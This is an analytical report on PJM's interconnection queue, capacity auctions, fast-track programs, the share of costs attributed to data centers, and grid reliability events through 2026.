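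3. PJM studies the group together in up to three phases to find out what grid upgrades the projects need. At decision points between phases, developers choose whether to continue or withdraw.
4. The developer signs an interconnection agreement. Most developers can't get financing before this point, according to Utility Dive.

PJM expects the process to take one to two years, depending on how much a project affects the grid.

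### Four years without new applications

In May 2022, 2,700 projects totaling more than 250 gigawatts were waiting in the queue. That was well above the region's generating capacity, and over 95% of it was wind, solar and storage. PJM stopped processing new applications that year, and FERC approved its plan to clear the backlog first. Utility Dive reported that PJM would send about 450 projects that needed only minor grid upgrades through a fast lane. It would study the rest in two "transition cycles", finishing in mid-2025 and mid-2026, and start processing new applications in early 2026.

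The Organization of PJM States complained that PJM's proposed studies would take 710 days, while FERC was considering a limit of 555 days for all grid operators, according to pv magazine USA's *All 13 states in PJM grid region* (2022).

PJM then fell behind its schedule. In February 2026, it was still negotiating and signing agreements for 84 projects from the first transition cycle, totaling 14,375 megawatts. PJM now plans to finish the second cycle on 26 February 2027, about eight months late.

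The queue reopened in 2026 after four years without new requests, according to Zhang (2026) in *More than 800 generation projects seek to connect to PJM*. By the April deadline, developers had submitted 811 projects totaling 220 gigawatts. PJM accepted 715 of them, and 617 remained when studies began on 28 September.

| Gigawatts of maximum output | Applied (April) | Accepted (August) | Entered studies (September) |
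|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 105.8 | 99.8 | 81.1 |
| Storage | 66.5 | 60.0 | 50.1 |
| Nuclear | 17.9 | 17.3 | 17.6 |
| Solar | 14.8 | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| Solar with storage | 8.9 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Wind | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Total, including others | 220 | 201.5 | 168.6 |

Gas made up almost half of the total. Four years earlier, the queue had been nearly all renewables and storage. The shift matters for the shortage because gas plants get much higher accreditation ratings than solar panels.

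Most of this capacity may never be built. PJM (2026) reported processing more than 300 gigawatts since 2020, of which 103 gigawatts had signed agreements. If about a third of the new group also signs, roughly 55 to 60 gigawatts would have agreements, though the tougher entry rules could raise the share. Most of this group's agreements will not come until 2028, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026).

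PJM is using HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's Tapestry, to check applications and expects it to shorten the studies. In June 2026, the trade group Advanced Energy United saw progress on interconnection reform among grid operators but no evidence yet that they were processing applications faster (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*).

### Approved but not built

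The backlog of approved projects grew even while the queue was closed. PJM counted 46 gigawatts in mid-2025 and about 57 in February 2026, including projects whose developers had not yet signed the agreements PJM offered them. Signed agreements alone covered 51 gigawatts in August and 49 at the end of September, according to PJM (2026). PJM did not say how much of that drop came from plants opening and how much from cancellations.

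These totals overstate how much the projects would help in a shortage. Most of the approved capacity is solar, wind and batteries, according to Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power*. Solar and wind can be relied on for only a fraction of their maximum output.

One of several reasons developers aren't building is that gas turbines and large transformers now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. The company behind a $2 billion gas plant asked, because of turbine backlogs, to change its project partway through PJM's fast-track review. PJM opposed the request as unfair to other developers (Howland, 2026, *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*).

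Permits are another common obstacle. PJM says an interconnection agreement is in some cases "merely a ticket to a contentious local battleground". It cites a Columbia University estimate that at least 30% of large wind and solar projects nationwide are canceled while developers seek site approval. In PJM's records, permitting caused 29% of the changes to construction schedules between 2023 and 2025. That figure counts schedule changes, not megawatts, so it doesn't show how much capacity permitting delayed. Other causes included late equipment, some of it for the utilities' own grid work.

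Some states have begun to make permitting easier. In February 2026, Delaware's governor signed an order to streamline it, and Ohio revised its energy rules in 2025.

Even a project with permits needs lenders, who want more certainty about its earnings than PJM's one-year capacity prices provide. Building a large gas plant takes roughly five years, and higher interest rates have made that wait more expensive. *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026) argues on behalf of power plant owners that developers need both contracts with data centers and more transmission lines.

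States can also offer contracts. New Jersey has selected three battery projects totaling 355 megawatts and is seeking another 645, and Maryland passed a law that lets regulators buy more than 800 megawatts of storage. PJM would offer contracts of up to 15 years in its planned one-time purchase.

### Late auctions

PJM normally holds its auctions three years before the period they cover, but the schedule slipped when FERC ordered a pause in the auctions as part of a case that Calpine, a power company, and others had begun in 2016. By July 2025, the lead time had fallen to about ten months, even though PJM had been holding auctions close together to catch up.

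| Delivery year | Auction | Lead time | New plants and upgrades (accredited) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | About 10 months | 2,669 MW |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | About 18 months | 774 MW |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | About 23 months | 525 MW |

New supply fell as the lead time grew, which seems to contradict the critics. But the auctions were also closer together, so developers had less time to bring forward new projects. PJM (2025) pointed out that only five months separated the first two auctions in the table. Adjusted for the gaps between auctions, new supply still fell, from about 220 megawatts per month to 155 and then 75.

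A lead time of 23 months may be too short to show the benefit of more notice, since a new gas plant takes about twice as long. Of the 525 megawatts in the latest auction, 317 came from new plants and 208 from upgrades to existing ones, according to Power Magazine.

On the normal schedule, the 2027/28 auction would have taken place around May 2024. PJM had tripled its forecasts of demand growth that January, so developers could have seen a high price three years before the delivery year instead of 18 months. That would still have been too late to start a new gas plant, but it might have helped batteries, upgrades and projects that already had agreements. Holding earlier auctions on time would probably have helped less, because PJM's forecasts did not yet show the surge in demand.

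FERC shares the blame for the delays, but PJM acknowledges initiating many of the frequent changes to its market rules. The lead time should be about 30 months for the December 2026 auction and return to three years in May 2027, according to OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time* (2026).

### Retirements and state policy

Plant owners in PJM's territory retired about 54 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2011 and 2023. Many of the retired plants burned coal, and developers replaced them largely with efficient gas plants while demand was nearly flat. The retirements used up the region's surplus capacity shortly before data center demand began to rise rapidly.

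PJM told Reuters in 2025 that state policies had closed fossil-fuel plants too early. But its February 2026 report on the capacity shortfall attributes coal retirements to economics and environmental regulations, and its two examples are federal limits on wastewater and on mercury and other toxic air pollution. The report says the turnover was "manageable and even economically efficient" at the time. State policies may have closed some plants early, but the report doesn't estimate how many.

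Retirements continue to offset some new supply. Coal capacity in the July 2026 auction fell by 2,941 megawatts, according to PJM (2026). Of that, about 2,000 megawatts had switched to gas and stayed in the market. The remaining loss of roughly 900 megawatts was more than the 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades.

Some owners have kept plants open because prices rose. PJM (2025) reported that before the July 2025 auction, owners canceled plans to retire 17 units with about 1,100 megawatts of capacity. Federal orders have kept other plants running. The region's total installed supply rose by 4,344 megawatts for 2027/28 and 1,294 megawatts for 2028/29, so retirements alone can't explain why the shortage persisted.

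### The fast track for 51 projects

In February 2025, FERC approved a one-time fast track called the Reliability Resource Initiative, over the objections of renewable energy developers. It let PJM add about 50 projects to the second transition cycle and study them up to 18 months sooner. Developers had two weeks to apply. PJM received 94 applications, scored them mainly on accredited capacity and opening date, and chose 51 because two projects tied for the last spot.

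Thirty-nine of the projects were upgrades to existing plants, but the 12 new plants would provide 7,253 of the 9,361 megawatts of accredited capacity, according to PJM. Developers expected to open 90% of the projects by 2030 and all of them by 2031.

In its February 2026 report, PJM listed 41 fast-track projects totaling 7,897 megawatts, down from the original 51 projects, but did not explain the drop. The report mentions withdrawals from the wider study group, which may explain some of it. The remaining projects are due to complete their agreements in February 2027, nearly two years after PJM selected them.

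The best-known project is the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a different reactor had a nuclear accident in 1979. The owner, Constellation, has renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center. In July 2025, Reuters reported that the plant was not expected to start before 2027, even with fast-tracking. Crane already has a site, a reactor and a contract with Microsoft, which most new plants lack.

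### The second fast track

In June 2026, FERC approved another temporary route, the Expedited Interconnection Track. PJM can accept up to ten projects a year in 2026 and 2027, and expects developers to sign agreements about ten months after applying. Each project must provide at least 250 accredited megawatts, be able to open within three years, and have a state's commitment to help speed up its permits.

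The size requirement favors some technologies. At the 2028/29 ratings, a project would need about 320 megawatts of combined-cycle gas, 424 of four-hour batteries or 2,500 of solar to reach 250 accredited megawatts. PJM described the threshold as a compromise between 100 and 500 megawatts and said that several battery projects in its queue were large enough.

Critics also doubted that the program would do much. Shapiro argued that ten projects a year were too few. Filling all 20 places with minimum-size projects would add 5,000 megawatts, less than the latest shortfall, though many projects could be larger. Vistra, a power company, objected that PJM had not shown how the timing would help projects enter upcoming auctions. FERC replied in its *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026) that PJM's plan had to be reasonable, not the best available.

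In October 2026, PJM (2026) announced the first three projects: an 860-megawatt battery in Pennsylvania, an 800-megawatt battery in Ohio and a 455-megawatt upgrade to a Pennsylvania gas plant. All are due to open in mid-2029. If the batteries can run for four hours, together they would count as about 950 accredited megawatts at the 2029/30 ratings.

### The plan to halve study times

On 16 November 2026, PJM proposed cutting its standard studies from two years to one. Under the plan, which it calls Fast Energization, PJM would study new plants together with data centers and other large customers. It would also require financial commitments earlier, so that weak projects drop out before they hold up others. PJM (2026) asked FERC for a decision within 120 days.

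Some of the companies that need the power oppose the combined "mega queue." Writing for a group of corporate energy buyers in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026) argues that it would slow connections for both power plants and customers. PJM has not yet completed a full cycle under its current system, so it has little evidence of how well its new approach of studying projects in groups works.

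### Could faster approvals have prevented the shortage?

Since 2020, developers have terminated agreements for about 24 gigawatts of projects that PJM had already approved, including 13.5 gigawatts of gas. Even at the lowest 2028/29 rating for gas plants, the gas projects would have provided about 9 gigawatts of accredited capacity, more than the shortfall in either recent auction. After several years in the queue, a developer may find that costs have risen and the project no longer makes financial sense, but PJM doesn't report how long these projects had waited for approval.

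PJM writes that a plant due to open by June 2027 probably entered the queue between 2015 and 2021, and argues from those dates that developers made their decisions before prices rose. But the dates also imply a wait of roughly 6 to 12 years between application and opening, partly caused by the old study process.

The closed queue was especially harmful after prices jumped in July 2024. Apart from the two-week fast-track window, a developer who wanted to respond with a new project had to wait until 2026 to apply and might not sign an agreement until 2028. A gas plant whose 44 months of work began only then would open around 2032.

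Neighboring grids have also made more use of a shortcut that lets a new battery share an existing plant's connection. The Midwest's grid operator is studying about 15 gigawatts of such projects and the Southwest Power Pool about 14, while PJM has had limited results (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes option to jumpstart surplus interconnection pathway*). Observers told Howland that PJM's rules were holding these projects back. Utility Dive reported that FERC had approved changes to those rules in February 2025.

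Solar adds little accredited capacity, so a faster queue would have helped less than one might expect from the 250-gigawatt backlog. But at the 2028/29 ratings, about 11.6 gigawatts of four-hour batteries would have covered the latest shortfall. No one knows how many developers would have built them.

PJM's position has shifted. In July 2025, it said the queue had not caused the supply shortfall. Seven months later, in a report, it listed the "queue transition" among the causes and called the old queue "a primary source of delay", but it argued that the main obstacles now come after projects are approved.

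## How much of the cost comes from data centers

PJM's last four capacity auctions cost $63.6 billion in total. The market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of that, or 46%, to data centers. Other analysts attribute more of the cost to PJM's rules, unreliable power plants or the interconnection queue. Their estimates are hard to compare because several of them can count the same dollar.

### The monitor's method

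The monitor removes data center demand from PJM's forecast, recalculates the auction result, and compares the total cost with the actual one. It uses the same method to test other changes. For example, Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025) examines the effect of the price cap and floor.

| Delivery year | Data center demand in forecast (MW) | Actual cost | Cost without data centers | Difference | Share of actual cost |
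|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 | $14.7 billion | $5.4 billion | $9.3 billion | 63.5% |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 | $16.1 billion | $8.9 billion | $7.3 billion | 45.1% |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 | $16.4 billion | $9.9 billion | $6.5 billion | 39.6% |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 | $16.4 billion | $10.1 billion | $6.3 billion | 38.2% |

Monitoring Analytics published the $9.3 billion estimate in June 2025 and the $6.3 billion estimate in July 2026. The differences for the two middle years are calculated from percentages in the State of New Jersey's report and a three-auction total of $23.1 billion reported by Utility Dive.

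The $9.3 billion in the first row is 63% of the total cost of the 2025/26 auction. This figure is commonly misquoted. For example, IEEFA, an energy research group, wrote that data centers caused 63% of the price increase. The cost had risen by $12.5 billion from the year before, so $9.3 billion would be about 75% of the increase. Even that percentage is imprecise, because the monitor compared the auction with a hypothetical one without data centers, not with the previous year's.

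### How 5% of demand can account for most of the cost

Suppose a region's capacity target is 100 megawatts and suppliers offer 102, all at very low prices. The region's demand curve sets a price of $300 per megawatt-day when capacity equals the target, and $30 less for each megawatt above it. With a surplus of 2 megawatts, the price is $240 per megawatt-day, and the region pays $24,480 a day for all 102 megawatts.

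Without the 5 megawatts of data centers, the target falls to 95 megawatts, the surplus grows to 7, and the price drops to $90. The region still buys 102 megawatts but pays $9,180, so data centers accounted for 62.5% of the original cost while making up 5% of the target.

The real auction for 2025/26 looked much like this. Data centers made up about 5% of forecast peak demand, and including them raised the cost by 174% but the capacity PJM bought by only 1.7%, according to the State of New Jersey. Most of the extra money therefore went to capacity that PJM would have bought anyway.

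### How the cap and floor shrink the estimate

Forecast data center demand nearly tripled over the four auctions, but the cost that the monitor attributes to it fell by a third, in large part because of the price limits.

In the example, suppose data centers add another 5 megawatts, bringing the target to 105 and leaving the region 3 megawatts short. The demand curve would set a price of $390, for a daily cost of $39,780. Removing all 10 megawatts of data centers would cut the cost to $9,180, a difference of $30,600. With a price cap of $270 and a floor of $150, the region would pay $27,540 with data centers and $15,300 without them, so the measured effect would fall to $12,240 even though data center demand is the same.

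Without the cap, the monitor found, data centers would have raised the cost by 278% for 2026/27 and 283% for 2027/28, compared with 82% and 65.5% under the cap, according to the State of New Jersey. The monitor estimated that the price limits saved customers $13.1 billion in those two auctions, including $9.9 billion in the second, Utility Dive reported. Together, these figures imply that without the limits, data centers would have added roughly $14 billion to the cost of the first auction and $19 billion to the second. New Jersey's report mentions only the cap, but the monitor probably removed the price floor too, because the percentages imply that prices without data centers would have been below it.

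Customers never paid those larger amounts, but the falling figures in the table are not evidence that data centers were putting less pressure on the market.

### Existing and forecast data centers

PJM buys capacity for existing data centers and for those it expects to open. Its 2028/29 forecast includes 21,470 megawatts of data center demand. Of that, 16,436 megawatts were not in PJM's record of past demand, and the other 5,034 came from existing data centers.

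Most of the cost comes from forecast data centers rather than existing ones. For 2025/26, according to RTO Insider, the monitor attributed about $7.7 billion to forecast data centers, leaving about $1.6 billion for existing ones. For 2027/28, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) gives increases of 61% from forecast data centers and 4% from existing ones. The association calls the forecast projects "speculative". PJM made that forecast before it tightened its review of utilities' requests.

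This split depends partly on the order of the calculation. For 2025/26, it attributes about $1.7 million to each megawatt of forecast data centers and $0.5 million to each megawatt of existing ones, even though a new data center doesn't need three times as much capacity as an old one of the same size. The monitor removes the forecast data centers first, when the price is very high. By the time it removes the existing ones, the price can't fall nearly as far. In the opposite order, existing data centers would probably account for a larger share of the cost.

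If new data centers had to bring their own power plants, the cost of serving existing data centers would remain, but the monitor expects that the uncertain forecast would have little or no effect on other customers, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities.

### What other customers pay

The $29.4 billion is an increase in total payments, and data centers pay some of it. They make up about 13% of the forecast peak for 2028/29. If all of them open and pay in proportion to that share, they will cover about $2.1 billion of that year's $16.4 billion. Other customers would then pay about $4.2 billion more than in an auction without data centers, rather than the full increase of $6.3 billion. If many of the projects never open, other customers will pay more of the increase.

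In the first half of 2026, data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale cost of power through the capacity market, according to Monitoring Analytics. For a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month, that is about $10 a month. The $11.11 was 9.7% of the total cost of $114.50, and a 10.7% increase over the $103.40 that power would have cost without data centers' effect on the capacity market. The firm's presentation mislabels the 9.7% share as an increase. Wholesale power cost $38.34 more per megawatt-hour than a year earlier, and the $11.11 equals less than a third of that rise.

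The monitor's $29.4 billion estimate could understate the total effect of data centers. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers have also raised energy and transmission costs, which the estimate does not include.

The estimate could also be too high, because it assumes that the same plants would have offered capacity even at much lower prices. Some would probably have closed, since owners canceled about 1,100 megawatts of planned retirements once prices rose. The monitor accepts that supply would eventually have tightened without data centers, but more slowly, giving developers time to respond. Its figures are therefore more reliable for a single auction than for estimating what power would cost if data centers had never been built.

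Long-range projections are much less certain. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, projected that forecast data center growth would add about $70 a month to an average family's bill by 2028, according to E&E News' *Data center boom sparks sticker shock for PJM ratepayers*. The NRDC analysis focused on capacity payments, but at the 2028/29 price of $325, a household responsible for 3 kilowatts will pay only about $30 a month for all its capacity. Capacity charges therefore can't add $70 a month to that household's bill while the price cap lasts.

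### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

In September 2024, nine months before it published its first data center estimate, the monitor attributed much of the same price jump to PJM's rules. It estimated that the new accreditation method had added about $4.4 billion to the 2025/26 auction, Utility Dive reported. The monitor also calculated that requiring certain exempt plants to take part would have saved about $4.1 billion. These two figures and the $9.3 billion for data centers add up to $17.8 billion, which is more than the auction's total cost of $14.7 billion.

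The estimates overlap because each one changes only one condition. In the example with a target of 100 megawatts, removing 5 megawatts of data centers saves $15,300 a day, and so does a rule change that lowers the target by 5 megawatts. Adding the two savings gives $30,600, more than the region's entire bill of $24,480. Either change alone would have prevented most of the increase, so neither can be singled out as the real cause.

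In its response to the monitor, PJM (2024) did not dispute the calculations but argued that the monitor had drawn the wrong conclusions from them. PJM said the new rules caused less than 20% of the decline in surplus capacity between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions, and that under the old rules the surplus would still have fallen from 16,040 megawatts to 3,196.

PJM and the monitor can both be right, because PJM counted megawatts while the monitor counted dollars. PJM itself noted in its reply that small changes have outsized effects on price when supply is tight.

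Under the old rules, too, growing demand caused only part of the decline. PJM's figures imply that the higher peak forecast added about 3,500 megawatts to the requirement and a higher reserve target added about 4,300. Dominion's Virginia utility also returned to the auction that year after several years of arranging its own capacity (PJM, 2024).

PJM also accused the monitor of inconsistency. In 2023 the monitor had recommended excluding demand response and imported capacity from the auction. PJM calculated that excluding them would have raised the 2025/26 cost to $20.8 billion.

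*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the consultancy E3, attributed about half of the price increase between the two auctions to growing demand, mainly from data centers, and the rest to rule changes, plant retirements and other causes. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication.

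E3's 50% estimate is closer to the monitor's result than it appears. E3 measured only the change since the previous auction, when many data centers were already running, while the monitor also removed those existing data centers from its calculation.

### Did PJM undercount its power plants?

SemiAnalysis, the firm that rebuilt PJM's reserve model, makes a stronger case against PJM's rules. Its first article on the subject, *Are AI Datacenters Increasing Electric Bills for American Households?* (Mahesh, Eliahou Ontiveros and Pandey, 2026), blamed poor market design.

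In August 2026, Boswall and colleagues concluded that PJM had undercounted its existing capacity by about 4 gigawatts, for two reasons. Gas turbines produce more power in cold air, which PJM's ratings don't fully reflect. Owners have also protected their plants better against freezing since Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, when many plants failed.

The firm's $12 billion estimate covers two auctions. The firm calculates that a better model would have saved $6.7 billion for 2025/26, with PJM buying only 14 megawatts less, and $4.9 billion for 2026/27, with PJM buying 800 megawatts less. Such a large saving for 14 megawatts is plausible, since the monitor's data center estimate shows the same pattern. The $6.7 billion can't be added to the monitor's $9.3 billion for the same auction, because the sum would exceed the auction's total cost.

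Few outsiders can check SemiAnalysis's work, so it is harder to judge whether the 4 gigawatts exist. The firm also sells energy data, which gives it a commercial reason to present PJM's model as a costly failure.

PJM had already responded to part of the argument in 2024, when the monitor raised it. PJM agreed that gas plants might be able to supply more in winter, but gave two reasons for caution:

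- It had studied whether the grid could carry each plant's power only up to the amount the plant already had the right to deliver. Some of the extra winter output might not reach customers.
- If more winter power moved the risk of shortage toward summer, the reliability requirement could rise and cancel some of the benefit.

PJM said it had proposed a seasonal capacity market to deal with this, and that the monitor had opposed it. PJM's reply weakens the claim that every extra winter megawatt would have saved money, but PJM concedes that some capacity may have been left out of the count. Average accreditation rose for 2028/29 after better winter performance, which also partly supports SemiAnalysis's argument, although the average fell again the next year.

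SemiAnalysis also criticizes PJM for paying new and existing plants the same price. Separate auctions would avoid that, though some old plants might then close because they earned too little.

In its May 2026 report on market design, which the State of New Jersey quotes, PJM argued that data center growth and slow construction would have raised costs "even if all regulatory and market processes had operated flawlessly". That is a reasonable account of the recent shortages, but it is less convincing for 2025/26, when the region still had more capacity than its target and a few gigawatts more or less of accredited capacity could change the total cost by billions of dollars.

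### Unreliable plants, the queue and paying twice

NRDC's *The Real Reason Your Energy Bills Are Increasing in PJM* lists four causes of the 2025/26 price jump: unreliable fossil-fuel plants, the interconnection queue, data centers, and some plants charging customers twice.

NRDC argues that PJM had treated gas plants as more reliable than they were, so when PJM lowered their ratings, customers had to pay for capacity they thought they already had. If NRDC is right, the old price was too low because it didn't reflect a real risk of blackouts, and some of the increase was overdue. But SemiAnalysis believes the new ratings are too low, which would mean customers paid to guard against a risk that PJM had exaggerated.

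The complaint about paying twice concerns plants that customers pay, under separate contracts, to stay open past their planned retirement. PJM left these plants out of the 2025/26 auction and bought other capacity to replace them. PJM replied that the contracts required the plants to run only in limited circumstances, and it worried that including them would lower the auction price just when the region needed new plants. PJM has since changed its rules, so the exclusion explains part of the first price jump but not the high prices since.

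NRDC estimates that connecting even a fraction of the projects in the queue could save customers up to $7 billion. This estimate also overlaps with the others, because a new plant and a canceled data center both increase the surplus.

NRDC's posts emphasize different causes. One calls the price jump the "direct result" of unreliable fossil plants and the clogged queue, while *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM* attributes the $14.7 billion charge mostly to data centers driving up prices.

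### Do data centers usually raise electricity rates?

Outside PJM, electricity rates have often risen less where demand has grown. Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 quantitative studies. One, by the consultancy Bates White, found that Texas and Virginia had the largest growth in demand and the smallest rate increases, while rates rose most in California and New York, where demand fell. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, found a similar pattern across the states, except in the PJM region. However, a working paper from Georgia Tech found that rates in some US counties rose slightly on average after the first data center arrived.

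New customers can lower rates because much of a utility's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its wires and sells 1 million megawatt-hours, so customers pay $100 per megawatt-hour. A data center then buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours. The average price falls to $88 if serving the data center costs $10 million a year, but rises to $112 if it costs $40 million. In an earlier E3 study of Amazon data centers in four utility territories, the average site paid $3.4 million more than it cost to serve.

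Comparisons between states can't show that data centers caused the smaller increases, because developers look for cheap power and other factors also affect rates. California's rates, for example, rose partly because utilities spent heavily on preventing wildfires. An average rate can also fall without helping households, since large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour. When they buy a larger share of the electricity, the average drops even if nobody's rate changes.

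PJM differs mainly because of how customers pay for power plants. Where a utility owns its plants, a new data center may require an expensive new plant, but the cost of the old ones stays the same. In PJM's auction, a new data center can raise the price of both old and new capacity. Prices also stayed high because supply was too slow to respond. A study that uses only data from before June 2025, when the first large increase in capacity prices took effect, would miss most of this effect.

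Virginia, which is in PJM, has more data centers than any other state, yet its rate increases were among the smallest. Most of its households buy electricity from utilities that own power plants, which limits their exposure to the auction. E3 also studied Virginia for the state legislature's audit commission and found no evidence that data centers had shifted costs onto households or small businesses.

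E3's finding is consistent with the monitor's. E3 tested whether each group of customers pays the cost of serving it. If data centers push up the capacity price and everyone pays the same higher price, no group is subsidizing another by that test, but households still pay more.

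## How close the grid has come to a shortage

PJM did not have to cut off any customers due to a power shortage from January 2025 through October 2026. It came closest on July 2, 2026, when it used every available power plant and called on customers to cut their demand by about 6,100 megawatts. PJM had bought about as much capacity as it needed for that summer. The shortfalls in its last two capacity auctions are for the delivery years that begin in June 2027 and June 2028, so they did not affect supply that day.

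### What a thinner reserve margin means

PJM's one-day-in-ten-years standard works out to 0.1 days a year on which supply can't meet demand and some customers lose power. Each such day counts the same, regardless of how long the outage lasts or how large an area it affects.

The 14.7% reserve margin for 2028/29 is below the 20% needed to meet that standard, but PJM's auction report did not estimate how much the risk would rise. A blackout would still take extreme weather, an unusual number of plant breakdowns, or both.

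The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, expected PJM to have a reserve margin of 26% in summer 2026. With very high demand and many plants out of service, it expected the margin to be only 3.8%, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026). NERC also says the region is at high risk of energy shortfalls over the next five years.

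Two studies have estimated the risk in 2030. Synapse's *The Next Decade in PJM*, written for the trade group Advanced Energy United, projected 1.6 days of outages a year, 16 times the standard, if the region keeps relying mainly on gas. A study for Pennsylvania's utility commission found more than 13 days a year in its worst case (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). The results differ so much because they depend on how many data centers and power plants open by 2030. Neither study calculated the risk at a reserve margin of 14.7%.

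### The steps before a blackout

PJM has several ways to stretch supply before it cuts anyone off. It usually takes them in roughly this order:

1. **Alerts.** PJM warns plant owners and utilities about extreme weather and calls plants and power lines back from maintenance. If it expects to need every available plant, it issues a maximum generation alert, which corresponds to the first of NERC's three emergency levels.
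2. **Paid demand reductions.** Demand response customers cut their use with 30 minutes to two hours of notice. PJM holds back one group until the second emergency level, because these customers switch to their own generators and their permits allow that only in an emergency, as Baker (2026), in *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3*, explains.
3. **Help from neighbors.** PJM can cut its exports and buy emergency power from other grids.
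4. **Backup generators.** With the Energy Department's permission, PJM can make data centers and other large customers run on their own generators. PJM added this step to its procedures in June 2026.
5. **Voltage reduction.** Utilities lower the voltage slightly, which makes many devices draw less power.
6. **Rotating outages.** At the third emergency level, utilities cut off groups of customers in turn to keep the whole grid from collapsing.

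PJM can skip steps or use them only where transmission lines are congested, such as around Baltimore, Washington and Northern Virginia.

### Summer 2025

PJM forecast a peak of 154 gigawatts for summer 2025. Demand rose above 160 gigawatts during a June heat wave, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Exceeds Forecast Summer Peak Load During June Heat Wave*. That also exceeded the 159 gigawatts NERC had projected for extreme conditions. PJM called on demand response six times that summer.

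Some customers in Baltimore lost power for about half an hour on August 11, when operators cut 20 megawatts of demand, roughly the amount used by 16,000 homes. Equipment failure at the Brandon Shores substation caused the cut, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2025), so more power plants would not necessarily have helped.

### Winter 2025/26

Demand rose above 130,000 megawatts every day from January 26 to February 2, 2026, during what PJM (2026) called the longest period of extreme cold since the 1990s.

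PJM had forecast a peak of about 147,200 megawatts for January 27, according to Particle.news' *PJM Manages Record Cold-Driven Demand Under DOE Emergency Order*. Demand must have stayed below that, because the winter record of 143,700 megawatts from January 2025 still stood the following November. The Energy Department had allowed PJM to use data centers' backup generators and to run power plants beyond their pollution limits. PJM did not use the generators, and it had not used the pollution waivers by the time of the Particle.news summary.

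### July 2, 2026

PJM knew several days ahead that July 2 might bring record demand. At 11:30 that morning, it told the first demand response customers to cut their use from 1:30 p.m. Some power plants then failed as demand approached its peak, and at 5 p.m. PJM called on the emergency group of customers as well. At 5:36 it ordered immediate reductions in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas. Measured demand peaked at 5:55.

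That evening, PJM also warned large customers in those areas that they might have to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes, but it never gave the order. The next day, Bresler (2026) wrote to the Energy Department in *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order No. 202-26-33* that PJM had been "close to having to trigger" this step if certain further problems had arisen. Even after taking that step, PJM could still have reduced voltage before resorting to rotating outages.

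The heat was severe, but PJM had planned for demand that high. Demand reached a preliminary record of 168,158 megawatts, counting demand response, just below the 169,128 megawatts PJM expected in one summer out of ten (Micek, 2026).

Plant breakdowns used up more of the reserves. About 18,400 megawatts of generation were out of service at the peak, compared with an average of 12,800 on the hottest days of recent summers. The extra 5,600 megawatts almost equaled the reduction PJM expected from demand response.

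The strain continued after demand began to fall. As the sun went down, the power PJM needed from sources other than wind and solar rose from 148,990 megawatts at peak demand to 153,498 later in the evening. PJM did not release most demand response customers until 9:30 p.m., and it called on them again the next day. It also cut exports, and for part of July 3 and 4 it imported more power than it sent out, according to Hanson (2026), in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*.

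A second heat wave in mid-July was easier to manage, partly by luck. Smoke from wildfires in Canada and Minnesota kept temperatures 2 to 7 degrees below the forecast. The smoke also reduced solar output, but people used less air conditioning.

### Tight supplies in mild weather

PJM later had to call on demand response even though demand was far lower. The table shows how outages grew in the autumn, when owners take plants out of service for maintenance.

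| Date in 2026 | Peak demand (MW) | Generation out of service (MW) | Demand response called? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2 | 162,713 | 18,363 | Yes |
| July 15 | 159,021 | Up to 17,707 that week | No |
| September 1 | About 152,800 | Up to 15,502 that week | Yes |
| September 17 | Just under 127,000 | Up to 37,916 that week | Yes |
| October 13–14 | Not published | More than 61,000 | Yes |

In October, PJM had only 66% of its generating capacity available, even after calling about 10,000 megawatts back from maintenance. More than two-thirds of the outages were planned. Souder (2026) explained in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that postponing more planned outages would have left plants less prepared for winter.

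Souder partly blamed data centers, whose steady demand leaves fewer low-demand months for maintenance. Data centers already add about 11,000 megawatts of demand, nearly twice what PJM expected demand response to provide on July 2. Unseasonable heat, transmission work and slow construction of power plants also contributed.

PJM called on demand response on 15 days between January 2025 and mid-October 2026, compared with eight days from 2015 to 2024. The increase shows that the grid is under more strain, but not every call meant the region was short of power plants. During a hot spell in May 2026, PJM (2026) asked for reductions of about 710 megawatts around Baltimore, Washington and Northern Virginia and another 110 around Columbus, Ohio, because of limits on local transmission lines. On September 1, PJM was also exporting power to neighbors with even hotter weather, and cooler temperatures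 in its northern areas had pushed more power south onto crowded lines.

### The winter of 2026/27

For the coming winter, PJM forecasts a peak of about 147,500 megawatts, which would be a winter record. It expects to have 182,426 megawatts of generation and to send about 3,200 megawatts to its neighbors. It also tested a scenario with demand of up to 152,200 megawatts and poor plant performance, and found that it could avoid blackouts by using demand response.

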